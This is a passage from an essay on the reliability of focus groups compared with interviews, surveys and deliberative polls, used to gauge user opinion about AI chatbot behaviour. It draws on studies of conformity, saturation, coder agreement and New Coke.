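Both explanations are plausible, but the groups also included nearly eight times as many men as the interviews did. Mental illness came up in six of the 40 interviews, or 15%. If each man in a group had been as likely to mention it as a man interviewed alone, it would have come up in about 29 of the 40 groups, but it came up in 15 at most. By this estimate, the average man was less likely to mention mental illness in a group, perhaps only because he had less time to speak. The experiment is good evidence that a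 focus group can bring out sensitive experiences, and that one group session will often bring out more of them than one interview, but it is not evidence that people are more candid in groups.

Earlier experiments also found that each person contributes less in a group. Edward Fern, a marketing researcher, compared focus groups with individual interviews in 1982. According to Asquith's summary in *Factors That Impact the Outcomes of Focus Group Sessions* (1994), people interviewed one at a time produced more ideas than the same number of people in a group, and groups of eight produced more than groups of four. A moderator made no difference to the number of ideas. Kidd and Parshall point out that Fern's participants had little emotional stake in the topic, so a moderator may matter more when participants care more about it.

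Asquith tried to check these findings with 96 people who discussed their television habits in groups of four, eight or twelve. People in larger groups contributed fewer ideas each, but group size explained only about 6% of the differences between individuals. How involved people said they had felt predicted their contributions much better, and Asquith concludes that moderators should work to involve everyone. However, participants reported their involvement after the discussion, and someone who has just contributed a lot of ideas will naturally say they felt involved.

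Another way to get more ideas is to make people think before they talk. In a nominal group, members write down their ideas alone before sharing them, and the organisers keep discussion to a minimum. De Ruyter (1996), in *Focus versus nominal group interviews*, asked customers in nominal and focus groups of five, seven and ten how a service could be better. The nominal groups suggested significantly more improvements, but the quality of the suggestions differed significantly only among the groups of seven. Nominal groups suit a developer who wants a long list of complaints about a chatbot. They are less useful for finding out whether one user's complaint makes sense to another, because members hardly talk.

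None of these counts shows whether a group's stated opinion is what its members think. Some market researchers tested this by asking focus groups and individuals the same business question, then interviewing the group members one by one. They concluded that the discussion did much to create the groups' consensus, which might not represent what the members thought individually. Both methods identified the main issues, but the groups supplied more breadth and context, while the interviews revealed more subtle attitudes. A follow-up interview is an imperfect check, since people may have changed their minds since the discussion or may want to please the new interviewer. But it lets quiet members express disagreement they may have held back in the group.

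### When influence is useful

Kidd and Parshall point out that social pressure may also decide whether people accept a product. This applies best to AI that people use or judge together, such as a tutor shared by a class or an assistant in a work team's chat. Parents may decide whether a homework tutor should give away answers partly by talking to other parents, and a focus group could show a developer which arguments change their minds. For example, parents might stop complaining that the tutor withholds answers after one of them says that a child who gets the answer at once learns nothing. Separate interviews would be unlikely to reveal this.

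To use influence as evidence in this way, researchers need to know what each person thought before the discussion. They also need participants who resemble the people who would influence one another outside the room. In the American experiments that Bond and Smith pooled, people conformed less to a majority of outsiders than to a majority of people like themselves, so a mixed group of strangers may understate the pressure among colleagues or friends. If an argument persuades people in only one group, they may have been responding to the speaker's charm.

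### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to have everyone record an opinion privately before anyone speaks. Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, lists two relevant causes of conformity: having to answer in front of the group, and not having committed to a different opinion beforehand. However, Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between experiments in which the majority would learn a participant's answer and the 14 in which it would not. Committing to an opinion does not fully protect people either. Mallinson and Hatemi had every participant state an opinion aloud before the discussion, and more than a third still switched. Commitment can also make people stubborn. In the same experiment, 29% said they had felt they had to dig in and defend their position, although six of them changed their minds.

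Private ratings are still worth having because they record independent opinions. If three people write down the same objection before the session, the analyst has three pieces of evidence, but there may be only one if a single person says it and two others nod. Researchers should collect the ratings early, preferably before telling participants that they will have to explain them to the group, since people sometimes adjust an opinion merely because they expect to discuss it.

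Participants can also write during the session, either by noting their reactions to a chatbot's reply before discussing it, as in a nominal group, or by holding the whole discussion in typed chat. Experiments with typed groups have had mixed results. In one, typed groups produced more ideas than spoken groups once the researchers adjusted for the number of contributions. In another, spoken groups produced more ideas in total but no more distinct ones. The case for writing before speaking is stronger, but de Ruyter's experiment supports it only as a way to get more ideas. It did not test whether the ideas were more honest.

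Smaller groups give each member more time to speak and, if Fay and colleagues are right, make it harder for one speaker to dominate. They reduce conformity much less, because one member of a group of four can still be outnumbered three to one. Mallinson and Hatemi saw no difference between participants who faced two opponents and those who faced four.

Organisers often separate people by sex, race or seniority so that those with less status can speak freely. There is some evidence that this works for women. In studies that Bischoping and Dykema review, women talked less than men in mixed groups, and less assertively than they did among women. But men tend to talk about personal matters more readily when women are present, so an all-male group might be a poor way to learn what men confide in a chatbot. People also tend to conform more to others like themselves, which is another drawback of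 separate groups. Most of the groups in this research had no moderator, and a moderator might have corrected some of the imbalance. Bischoping and Dykema found fewer than ten studies that systematically compared ways of running a focus group.

A good moderator can ask a quiet member to speak first, or ask whether anyone sees it differently before a third person agrees. Asch's result with a single ally suggests that this could help a lot, because a dissenter who hears one other person express doubt is no longer alone. Kidd and Parshall recommend that a second researcher sit in to note the order of speakers and any visible disagreement, and that the moderator read the main points back at the end for the group to confirm. The notes help an analyst see who spoke first and who merely followed. Reading the points back is less reliable, because anyone who kept quiet during the discussion has the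 same reasons to keep quiet then. It would be better to hand out the list and let people mark it privately.

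## Would a second set of groups give the same answer?

Suppose the developer repeats the fever-medicine study with six new parents, and this time the results include no complaints about the refusal. The recruiter may have found a different sort of parent. A parent who did mind may have kept quiet while sitting next to a nurse who approved of the refusal. The new moderator may have asked different follow-up questions or shown the group a slightly gentler reply. Or a parent may have complained, and a new analyst filed the remark under "wants more information". Any of these could change the result even if parents in general think the same as before.

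What people say in a focus group can depend as much on the mix of people in the room as on who they are. Bischoping and Dykema cite research in which members of minority groups contributed less than white participants to group problem-solving. Hollander (2004), in *The Social Contexts of Focus Groups*, argues that several social contexts, including participants' relative status, shape these discussions, and that researchers often ignore them. If a researcher runs each kind of group only once, nobody can tell whether an opinion reflects the participants themselves or that particular mix of people.

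There is less evidence about moderators. Inexperienced moderators may get less spontaneous talk, but Kidd and Parshall found that the range of concerns hardly differed between their most experienced moderator and a less experienced one. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who wants a list of objections, but it is one team's observation, and the balance of opinion can shift while the range of concerns stays the same. Market research moderators often repeat answers aloud, sometimes combining several people's remarks, which can hide a disagreement.

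### Groups in person and online

In *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online*, Guest, Namey, O'Regan and colleagues (2020) came close to running the same set of focus groups four times. They ran 24 groups with 123 women in North Carolina who had recently been pregnant. The women discussed what is safe during pregnancy, including vaccines and medical research. Six groups met in person, six by video, six in a live text chat, and six on a discussion board over several days. The same moderator asked every group the same questions in the same order.

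Four sets of six groups, with different people and in different settings, produced nearly the same list of themes. The researchers found 85 themes in the whole study, which also included interviews. The in-person groups covered 80 of them, the live chats 79, the discussion boards 77 and the video groups 75. The themes that only some formats produced were mostly rare, typically coming from a single group.

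This result is close to the best one could expect, but the conditions favoured agreement. Most of the women were white, well educated and in their early thirties. One team also drew up a single set of themes after reading the transcripts, which probably made the four lists look more alike than they would have if four teams had worked separately.

The formats differed more in how openly people disagreed. When the moderator asked participants how the Zika virus affected their views on abortion, someone contradicted an earlier speaker in five of the six groups in each typed format, three of the six video groups, and only one of the in-person groups. The researchers advise caution about this difference because they made many comparisons. Still, a developer who ran only the in-person groups might have reported a consensus that the typed groups would have contradicted.

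*Assessing the Effectiveness of Online Focus Groups Versus In-person Focus Groups* (Richard, 2018) randomly assigned 46 hospitality students to typed or in-person groups about sustainability in their industry. Here too, the two formats produced largely the same themes, and expert raters thought the ideas were about equally good. So a developer who wants a list of ideas can probably use whichever format is convenient, but it would be sensible to run some typed groups as well as in-person ones for a divisive question about refusals.

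### How soon new themes stop appearing

Researchers usually decide how many groups to run based on saturation, the point at which more groups add few or no new themes. Namey, Guest and McKenna (2016), in *Evaluating bang for the buck*, measured it using the transcripts from the randomised study of 350 men in Durham. They drew 10,000 random samples from the 40 focus groups, and as many from the 40 interviews, and counted how many sessions it took to reach a given share of all the themes. The median was three focus groups or eight interviews to reach 80% of the themes, and five focus groups or 16 interviews to reach 90%.

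Five groups of nearly eight men each add up to about 39 men, so the interviews needed far fewer people. The interviews also cost 20% to 36% less. The numbers of groups and interviews are medians, so a researcher who always stopped at the median would sometimes stop too early. FHI 360's *Riddle me this* reports that it took between 11 and 26 interviews to find 90% of the themes.

Other studies also found that a few groups bring out the main themes. *How many focus groups are enough?* (Guest, Namey and McKenna, 2017) found that three of the Durham groups were enough to identify all the most prevalent themes. *What Influences Saturation?* (Hennink, Kaiser and Weber, 2019) analyzed ten groups of South Asian adults in Atlanta who had discussed diabetes, diet and exercise. The first group produced 60% of the themes, the first four produced 94%, and no new ones came up after the sixth.

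However, these percentages are shares of the themes that the researchers found in their own data. A worry that none of the 350 men mentioned isn't in the total, so its absence can't lower the score. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024) examined five sets of 30 to 70 interviews and reached 90% of the codes (the labels that analysts attach to passages) after 15 to 23 interviews. But in every set, new codes kept appearing until the last interview or close to it. More interviews would probably have produced more codes, and the first 15 to 23 would then have covered less than 90% of the total.

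The questions can also make saturation come early. Braun and Clarke point out in *To saturate or not to saturate?* that saturation is almost inevitable if researchers derive their themes from the questions they asked. In the Atlanta study, 42% of the codes came from the discussion guide, and all of these had appeared by the second group. In Durham, the moderator did not bring up anything she had learned from earlier groups. The codes were also broad. One code, "experimentation", covered research studies, guinea pigs and teaching hospitals, whether the men described their own experiences or only their beliefs.

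Researchers who measure saturation accept much of this. FHI 360's *Exploring the parameters of "it depends"* suggests that two focus groups may be enough if the participants are very alike, the topic is simple, the questions are scripted and the analyst wants only broad themes. An analyst who prefers to keep small points separate will need many more. If a developer shows every group the same six conversations, the groups will soon run out of new objections to them, but they may have many about a seventh.

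It can also take several groups to understand a theme after it first comes up. In Atlanta, young men said that education came before exercise. Older women added that people didn't know exercise did anything beyond weight loss, older men mentioned the weather, and young women said they needed someone to go to classes with. An analyst who stopped after the first group would have recorded "barriers to exercise" as a theme but missed most of the barriers. Hennink and colleagues found that most themes they traced took at least five groups to reach the point where nothing new came up, and they recommend one or two groups for each combination of age and sex. NNLM's *How Many Interviews Does It Take to Assess A Project?* (2016) similarly warns that the Durham estimates apply to one population at a time. A developer who wants to hear from both doctors and patients needs a separate set of groups for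 each.

Even perfect saturation would not show how common a view is. A theme that one man raised once counts as much as one that came up in all 40 groups. Counting how much people talk about a theme doesn't solve this. In Kidd and Parshall's groups, construction workers spent more time discussing lapses of attention than tiredness as causes of injuries. They all agreed that tiredness was dangerous and that they could do little about it, so they had little more to say about it.

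Many researchers who claim saturation give little evidence that they reached it. *What about N?* (Carlsen and Glenton, 2011) reviewed published focus group studies and found 37 that explained how many groups they had run. Of these, 28 cited saturation, but 15 of the 28 did not describe convincingly how the researchers had established it. In one of the 15, the researchers ran three groups, apparently because they had determined that a small community would reach saturation after that many.

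### What 12 people can show

Suppose a developer runs two groups of six and, unusually, picks all 12 people at random from the model's users. If 5% of users hold a view, there is a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one of the 12 holds it. With 44 people, the number in STELA, the chance is 90%.

People who hold a view may not mention it. If each of them has a 30% chance of bringing it up, the chance that the researcher hears it falls to 17% with 12 people and 49% with 44. Even if one study finds the view, a second study of 12 people would still have only a 46% chance of including anyone who holds it.

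Majorities can also change from one group to the next. If nine of the 12 agree with a statement, the 95% interval for the share of all users who agree runs from about 47% to 91% (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples), so the developer can't be confident that most users agree. If 60% of all users actually agree, a random sample of 12 will contain a majority in favour only about two times in three. Two such samples will both contain one only about 44% of the time, even if the developer makes no mistakes in running either study.

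These figures assume that the 12 people answer independently, which people in a discussion do not. Statisticians describe how alike the members of a group are with a within-group correlation. It is 0 if they are no more alike than people from different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. The design effect is the number by which one has to divide the sample to allow for this:

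design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × within-group correlation

With six people per group and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2, so the 12 people provide about as much information as six independent people. The interval around nine out of 12 then widens to roughly 36% to 94%. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and a researcher with two groups can't estimate the real value well. Collecting private ratings before the discussion removes the part of the correlation that comes from talking, but not the part that comes from putting similar people together.

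The problem is worse in practice because recruited volunteers are not a random sample. Hennink and colleagues' participants came through magazine advertisements, community organisations, health fairs and screenings, and people who go to health fairs probably think about their health more than most. Someone who answers an advertisement for a study of chatbots may use them more, or distrust them more, than other people do. An interval doesn't account for this because it covers only the chance variation in random sampling. If the developer recruits a second set of groups through the same advertisement, the two sets may agree closely and both be wrong about users in general.

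### Counting people or counting groups

Researchers disagree about whether the unit of analysis, meaning the thing they should count, is the person or the group. Two groups of six people provide 12 independent pieces of evidence if the within-group correlation is 0, but only two if it is 1, because the number of people is then divided by a design effect of 6.

In the pregnancy study, the researchers counted groups rather than individual women. If three women in a group revealed that they had drunk alcohol while pregnant, the researchers recorded only the first disclosure, because it might have prompted the others. Kidd and Parshall think that neither the person nor the group is the unit of analysis, though an analyst may focus on either. They label every line of a transcript with its speaker so they can see how much of a theme came from one member. If someone keeps returning to a favourite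 subject, they may code only the first mention. In *Using and analysing focus groups*, Smithson (2000) argues that the analysis should reflect the interaction between participants, because it distinguishes the method. Counts leave out that interaction, such as how one parent's argument persuaded another parent.

Whether to count people or groups depends on the claim. One person is enough to show that an objection exists, but when a researcher reports that it keeps coming up, the number of groups in which someone raised it unprompted is a safer figure than the number of people who went along with it. Researchers can easily report both, for example by writing that five people in two of the eight groups raised it.

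### Would another analyst find the same themes?

Armstrong, Gosling and colleagues (1997), in *The Place of Inter-Rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, asked six researchers to identify the themes in the same focus group transcript. The researchers agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently. Weinberger, Ferguson and colleagues (1998), in *Can raters consistently evaluate the content of focus groups?*, got a more worrying result. Three trained raters read transcripts of heart patients and doctors discussing treatment decisions, and marked which factors on a list came up. The raters had written the list themselves after reading some of the transcripts. For between a third and a half of the factors, they still failed to agree on whether the factor was present.

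These results are compatible, because analysts can agree more easily on a few broad themes than on a long list of specific factors. A developer can probably rely on one analyst to find out whether tone came up, but it would be wise to have a second when checking whether anybody objected to a particular phrase.

Percentages of agreement can flatter the coders. Suppose two people read 100 remarks about a chatbot and each marks 20 as complaints about condescension. They mark ten of the same remarks, and there are 70 that neither marks, so they agree on 80%. But if each had marked 20 remarks at random, they would still have agreed on about 68%, since most remarks would have gone unmarked by both. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

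kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. According to Quirk's, a market research publication, a perfect score becomes less likely as the codes and answers grow more complex. Kidd and Parshall suggest testing agreement on a tenth of a transcript, and only for the main themes, because a single remark in a lively discussion may deserve several codes.

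*On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research* (Lakens, 2026) describes a 2013 study of interviews in which coders with a detailed codebook agreed 54% of the time on average, and 96% after they discussed their differences. Some of the discussion must have corrected real mistakes. But two coders are also a small group, and a research assistant may give way to a professor for the same reasons that a focus group participant gives way to a confident speaker. The 54% is the better guide to how often a new coder would agree with them on the same transcripts.

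There is still a good case for discussion between coders when the material is hard to interpret. In *Different Researchers, Different Results?*, Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues (2023) had 65 students and seven researchers code short pieces of computer security advice from a survey and interviews about why people trusted such advice. Working together helped more with the interviews. Focus group transcripts are at least as messy, so the best procedure is probably to code separately and record the agreement before discussing the codes.

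A high kappa shows that two people applied the same codebook consistently to the same words. It is only weak evidence that a second set of groups would give the same answer, because another team might have written a different codebook, and another six parents would have said different things. The coders could also misread a comment in the same way. If both code "I only wanted the number on the box" as "wants more information", they agree perfectly but miss the parent's complaint about feeling accused.

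Lakens describes one study that tested more than this. Two teams separately identified themes in the same written answers from education researchers about questionable research practices, without sharing a codebook, and their themes were largely similar. But the teams acknowledged that they had similar backgrounds, and written answers are easier to follow than six people talking at once.

### Is repetition the right test?

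Many qualitative researchers would reject this question. Braun and Clarke, who developed a widely used method called reflexive thematic analysis, argue that analysts create themes rather than find them in a transcript. Analysts interpret what people said, drawing on theory and context, so different analysts may reasonably create different themes. On this view, agreement between coders shows at best that they were trained to code alike, often with codes too shallow to be interesting. It also means that an analysis never exhausts the data, because new interpretations are always possible, and that researchers should judge an analysis by its depth and how well it answers the research question. Hennink's *Focus Group Discussions* offers guidelines for judging each stage of a focus group study, from design to presenting the findings.

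This is partly right, since we shouldn't expect a second group to repeat the first one's words, or two good analysts to write the same report. Suppose an analyst reads the complaints about the fever medicine and concludes that the parents were asking to be trusted more than they were asking for information. A second analyst might never think of that, but it could still be right, and it may be the most useful idea in the report. Checking for agreement would tend to filter out such ideas and keep the obvious ones.

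Lakens replies that researchers who give up on reliability can easily tell whatever story they like, and complains about studies whose researchers clearly wanted a particular result. This is a serious risk for a developer, which has commercial reasons to want to hear that users like its model. Lakens also disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues, who took their six analysts' different packaging of the themes as a sign that qualitative research is inherently subjective. Lakens thinks the agreement on themes matters far more, and that better instructions about the level of detail would have removed much of the difference in packaging.

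Lakens's argument is stronger when a developer intends to act on the findings. Braun and Clarke show that an interpretation can be valuable even if nobody else would have come up with it, but other people can still check it. A second analyst who is told the interpretation, that the parents want to be trusted, can search the transcripts for remarks that don't fit it well. A moderator can show a different group of parents one reply that gives the dose in a suspicious tone and another that withholds it respectfully, and see which they mind more. If they are happy with the suspicious reply as long as it gives the dose, the interpretation is probably wrong.

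A claim to have found the main objections needs a stricter test. A developer with eight groups could give four to one moderator and analyst and four to another. Both sets would come from the same pool of recruits and see the same conversations. If the two analysts write their lists of objections before seeing each other's, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many of the same objections a repeat would find. Showing different conversations to a further set of groups would help show how many of the objections were specific to the original examples.

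## Do focus groups and surveys agree?

A survey is a more independent check on focus groups than a second set of groups, because researchers choose people differently and question them one at a time. Some of the most direct comparisons of the two methods come from 1980s family planning programmes, whose managers wanted to know if they could save money by using focus groups instead of a survey.

### The comparison in Honduras

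Between May and August 1987, researchers studied what men aged 30 to 50 in low-income areas of Tegucigalpa and San Pedro Sula thought about sterilisation and family planning. They held 12 focus groups, then surveyed 959 men of the same ages in the same communities, with the same objectives. They divided the content into 43 variables, or things they wanted to find out, and classified each by how well the focus group and survey results matched.

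The researchers judged the results similar or highly similar for 27 of the 43 variables (62.8%). The groups provided more information than the survey on 24.4% of the variables, and the survey provided more on 19.5%. The groups gave more complete information on attitudes, while the survey was stronger on what the men knew, what they did and who they were. The researchers also learned more from the groups about most of the variables that mattered directly for planning, such as potential demand and the kind of service men would prefer. The groups cost 18% as much as the survey. The researchers concluded that the two methods could give comparable results for planning and managing a programme.

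That is a fair conclusion for a manager who wants to know what puts men off a clinic. But the results did not match well on the other 16 variables, and a manager who had paid only for the groups could not have known which 16 they were. Spending the savings on more groups would not have helped much. The price of the survey would have bought about 67 groups, but even that many would not have given a trustworthy percentage, whereas a simple random sample of 959 men gives one to within about three percentage points.

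Ward, Bertrand and Brown (1991), in *The Comparability of Focus Group and Survey Results*, reported closer agreement. They compared the two methods in three studies, one of attitudes to vasectomy in Honduras and two follow-ups of sterilised women in Guatemala and Zaire. Across the studies, the results were similar on 88% of the variables, and the focus groups added detail in half of the cases.

Both reports appear to use the same Honduran research, so the jump from 62.8% to 88% is puzzling. If each country contributed the same number of variables, the methods must have produced similar results for nearly every variable in Guatemala and Zaire. Honduras may have contributed fewer variables, or the researchers may have defined "similar" differently in the two reports.

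Researchers can easily stretch what counts as agreement, because a survey result is a number and a focus group result is usually a sentence. If 35% of surveyed men say they would consider a vasectomy, and the focus group analyst has written that "some men were open to the operation", most people would call the results similar. But the sentence would fit 15% or 60% about as well. A researcher who already knows both results and wants the cheaper method to work can easily judge the match too generously. A stricter test would be to have the analyst guess the percentages from the transcripts before anyone runs the survey, and then measure the errors.

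Ward and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the types of variables for which focus groups are appropriate. This is sensible, but it makes agreement easier to find, because researchers may call a variable inappropriate when groups give poor answers about it. These studies suggest that groups usually point in roughly the same direction as a survey when people discuss something familiar, such as how many children they want. Fewer people have a settled view on when a chatbot should refuse a request, so groups and surveys may not agree as well on that question.

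### When the two disagree

In *Scanning for satisfaction or digging for dismay?*, Carlsen and Glenton (2012) describe a disagreement between their own focus groups and survey. Doctors in the focus groups were generally negative about clinical guidelines, the official advice on how to treat particular conditions, but this hostility did not appear in a follow-up postal survey. The researchers could not find a flaw in either study that convincingly explained the difference.

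Carlsen and Glenton suggest that the two methods are biased in different directions. People tend to play down problems when filling in a questionnaire, while people in a group may encourage one another to complain. Carlsen and Glenton have better evidence for the questionnaire effect than for the group effect, which they call an open question, though it fits the experiments in which discussion pushed groups further in the direction they already leaned. If they are right, surveys will make users seem happier with a model than they are, and focus groups will make them seem more annoyed. In their chatbot study, Bergman and colleagues set aside the participants' praise and turned the complaints into rules, which would have strengthened any bias toward complaint.

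The truth probably lies between the two, but a developer would need other evidence to know where. Data on how often the doctors followed the guidelines would help settle their case, and a developer could similarly check whether people who complain about a refusal stop using the model.

Surveys and focus groups can also disagree because they ask different people. In *Evaluating a Web-Based Health Risk Assessment With Tailored Feedback* (Vosbergen, Mahieu and colleagues, 2014), employees of seven Dutch companies commented on an online health check in a survey, and six industrial designers discussed it in a focus group. The designers raised only ten of the 137 issues that the employees raised. The employees wrote more about whether the check was useful and had met their expectations, while the designers talked more about how it presented information. The study shows little about focus groups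 as a method, because the designers were not the product's intended users, but it gives developers a good reason not to consult their own staff in place of users.

### Opinions people had not formed

Survey researchers have to decide in advance what to ask and which answers to offer. If parents dislike an AI's refusal because it sounds like an accusation, but the survey only offers "too long", "too vague" and "not helpful", most of them will tick one of those boxes and the researchers will never learn the real reason.

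People also answer questions they have never thought about. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and other political scientists asked people around Cincinnati whether the "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third of them gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. Some may have guessed from the name what the act was about, which is reasonable, but the survey's percentages would combine their guesses with other people's firm convictions.

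People can easily answer questions about AI behaviour without having a considered opinion. Most can say yes or no within two seconds when asked whether a chatbot should tell a parent how much fever medicine to give. In a focus group, the same people might ask which medicine it is or whether the chatbot knows the child's weight, and one of them might admit to having no idea. The moderator then learns that they had barely formed an opinion. Half an hour later the group's opinion is better informed, but the participants have formed it together. If people had no opinion beforehand, neither a survey nor a focus group can recover one.

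In a survey, the first answer is also usually final. VanLandingham, Knodel and colleagues (1994), in *Aren't sexual issues supposed to be sensitive?*, used focus groups and individual interviews to study extramarital sex among married men in Thailand. Several men denied having had extramarital sex, then acknowledged it later in the same interview. A questionnaire would have recorded the denials. The longer conversation helped here, rather than the group setting, because the researchers asked about the men's own behaviour only in the private interviews.

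### New Coke

On 23 April 1985, Coca-Cola replaced the 99-year-old formula of its main drink in the United States with a sweeter one. Fisher (1985), in *Coke's Brand-Loyalty Lesson*, reported that the company had spent about $4 million testing the new taste on nearly 200,000 people. The company said that drinkers preferred it by 55 to 45 in blind tests and by 61 to 39 when they knew which drink was which, according to Sobel (2021), in *Coca-Cola Introduces a New Formula*. Coca-Cola then received more than 40,000 letters and 400,000 phone calls from angry customers (Levy and Young, 2020, *Promise, Trust and Betrayal*). *New Coke*, the company's own history, says that it announced the old formula's return after 79 days.

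In 1992 the marketing scholar Robert Schindler argued that Coca-Cola's focus groups had given a clue to what would happen with New Coke, though people often tell the story as a failure of market research in general. Some loyal Coke drinkers in the groups objected strongly to any change, and their anger affected the others. The Branding Journal's *New Coke* describes a 1982 survey in which the company asked 2,000 people in ten cities individually. In that survey, 10% to 12% of Coke drinkers said they would be unhappy, and about half of those would get over it. The researchers trusted these numbers more and dismissed the objectors in the groups as a minority.

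The Coke drinkers who objected were a minority, and the survey probably counted them correctly. If 12% of Coke drinkers would be upset, a random group of eight has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, so most groups would have heard the objection even though few drinkers shared it. The groups also showed how other people reacted once somebody objected, which the survey could not measure. After the launch, objectors could sway other people in the same way through newspapers, at work and on television.

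The company's weekly polls of 900 consumers are the best evidence for Schindler's reading. Fisher reports that 53% of shoppers said they liked the new drink before 30 May, but only 30% did by the time the company gave in. That fall is too large to be chance, and the drink tasted much the same in July as in May. Coca-Cola's president also said he overheard someone at his country club who liked the new drink but was determined not to let the company know. However, we can't tell from the polls how much of the fall was due to other people's influence and how much to watching the old drink disappear from the shops.

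Other details fit Schindler's account less well. Sobel describes a focus group in which the company's advertising agency disguised the question, asking how people would feel if a new version of "Product X" had succeeded in a nearby town and was now coming to theirs. The participants foresaw no problem, apparently because they assumed they could keep buying the old version. Fisher writes that Coca-Cola also never told its tasters that the new drink would replace the old one. So the taste tests missed the backlash at least partly because of what the company asked, and individual tasters who knew the plan might have given some warning of the backlash. In its own history, Coca-Cola blames the tests for missing people's bond with the drink and does not mention focus groups.

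New Coke is also an example chosen in hindsight. It is famous because the public reacted as badly as the angriest people in the groups. Focus groups may have turned just as firmly against many products that went on to sell well, but marketing scholars have little reason to write about those. The case shows that a group can reveal a social reaction that a count of individual opinions misses, but it doesn't show how often such a reaction spreads to the public.

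For an AI developer, the wording of the question matters at least as much as the choice of method. A developer might show people unlabelled replies from an old model and a new one and ask which they prefer. This is a good way to compare the replies, but it doesn't show how people who are fond of the old model will feel when it is gone. To learn that, the developer has to tell them that the old model is being removed.

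### Groups, then a survey, then groups again

Since the two methods are prone to different errors, researchers often use them in turn. They hold focus groups to find the issues and the words people use, then run a survey to count how many people share each view, then hold more groups to explain the results. Merton wanted something close to the first two steps. By the mid-1990s, about 60% of focus group studies combined the groups with a survey or another method.

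Focus groups held before a survey can correct a questionnaire that its writers have filled with their own concerns. Kaufman, Smolinske and Keswick (2005), in *Assessing poisoning risks related to storage of household hazardous materials*, held one focus group before a telephone survey in Michigan and used it to cut the survey from 30 minutes to 12. The group also helped them see links between topics, such as reading labels on food and reading them on dangerous chemicals. A shorter questionnaire costs less and is less tiring, but people may not answer it more accurately. Bischoping and Dykema found very little research on how well focus groups improve questionnaires, so the argument for holding them first rests mostly on common sense.

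In the fever-medicine example, the developer could turn the parent's remark into a survey question and ask a thousand parents, "Did this reply make you feel you had done something wrong?" The survey can show whether 4% or 40% of parents felt accused. The developer should also let parents say they have no opinion, and include a few who have never used a chatbot if it hopes to win them as users.

Researchers use the second round of groups to find reasons for results that the survey data don't explain. *The value of focus-group research in targeting communication strategies* (Shafritz and Roberts, 1994) describes how this worked for childhood vaccination in Kenya, Burkina Faso and Niger. Surveys showed that many mothers in Kenya and Burkina Faso brought a child for the first vaccination but never finished the series, and that in Niger even families with a clinic within reach were not using it.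 The researchers then held 62 focus groups across the three countries, mostly with parents, to find out why.

In Niger, mothers interviewed as they left the clinic had seemed satisfied with the staff. In focus groups, the main reason mothers gave for missing vaccinations was that health workers treated people badly. Shafritz and Roberts point out that the groups met away from "the watchful eye of the health workers", so the location may have mattered more than the presence of other mothers. Private interviews at home might have brought out the same complaint.

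The groups could also mislead. Kenyan mothers complained that health workers hardly told them anything, and a project team with no other evidence might have trained the workers in what to say. But the workers explained things well when the team watched them at work. They knew how to do it but often didn't bother, so the team tried to motivate them instead, partly by appealing to their wish for respect. A developer can make a similar check by reading real conversations, with users' permission. If parents say that a model always refuses to discuss doses, it may in fact usually answer, and the parents may be remembering the refusals.

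Running all three steps can take so long that the developer replaces the model before the last groups meet. Developers have used parts of the sequence. OpenAI has had people rank model replies, and Anthropic has combined survey questions with interviews. If there is time for only two steps, which two to run depends on what the developer already knows. A developer with thousands of written complaints from users probably has enough issues to start with the survey, and can use groups afterward to explore whatever the survey fails to explain. If the developer is writing rules for a new kind of product, it should start with the groups, because it does not yet know what to ask.

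## Do structured deliberations give sounder answers?

A survey often records an opinion that someone formed while reading the question. A focus group gives people longer to think, but their conclusions may depend on who spoke first. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what a cross-section of the public would think after hearing the arguments on each side. Meta began using the method in 2022 and has used it since 2023 to ask people how chatbots and AI agents should behave.

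The organisers first survey a random sample of people, or as close to one as they can recruit. They invite some to the discussions and keep others as a control group, who only fill in the survey twice. Those invited receive a briefing, checked by outside experts, with arguments for and against each proposal. The organisers then assign them at random to small groups. Meta uses groups of 8 to 10, which meet by video with software as the moderator. Each person may speak for up to 45 seconds before the next in the queue gets a turn (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, *Beyond Polarization*, 2026). The software prompts people who have said nothing and intervenes if someone is rude. Towards the end, each group writes questions for a panel of experts with competing views, and all the groups meet to hear the answers. After one or more rounds, the participants fill in the same survey again, in private.

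Most focus groups share few features with a deliberative poll besides the conversation. Their members are not a random sample, nobody briefs them on both sides, and no expert is there to correct mistakes. In a deliberative poll, the parents discussing fever medicine could have asked a pharmacist how often people misread the box. Focus group studies also rarely have a control group, and STELA had none.

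A deliberative poll is worse at revealing unexpected views, because participants discuss proposals the organisers wrote. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, where people worked through 38 proposals in a weekend. Participants could raise other objections in the small groups, but the final survey, like any other, could not count them. The method therefore suits a developer who already knows the options and wants to learn which ones people prefer after hearing the arguments.

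### Measuring what a discussion does to opinions

Critics of deliberation worry that talking makes people converge, pushes them to extremes, or pulls them towards whatever the more privileged members think. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), turned these worries into measures. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 are the extremes and 0.5 is neutral, and calculated three numbers for each group on each issue:

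homogenization = spread before − spread after

polarization = (mean after − mean before) × side

domination = (mean after − mean before) × direction

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's answers. "Side" is +1 if the group's mean started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. "Direction" is +1 if the socially advantaged members' mean started above the whole group's and −1 if it started below. A positive result means the feared effect occurred, and a negative result means the opposite happened. For example, a group with negative polarization moved towards the middle or past it.

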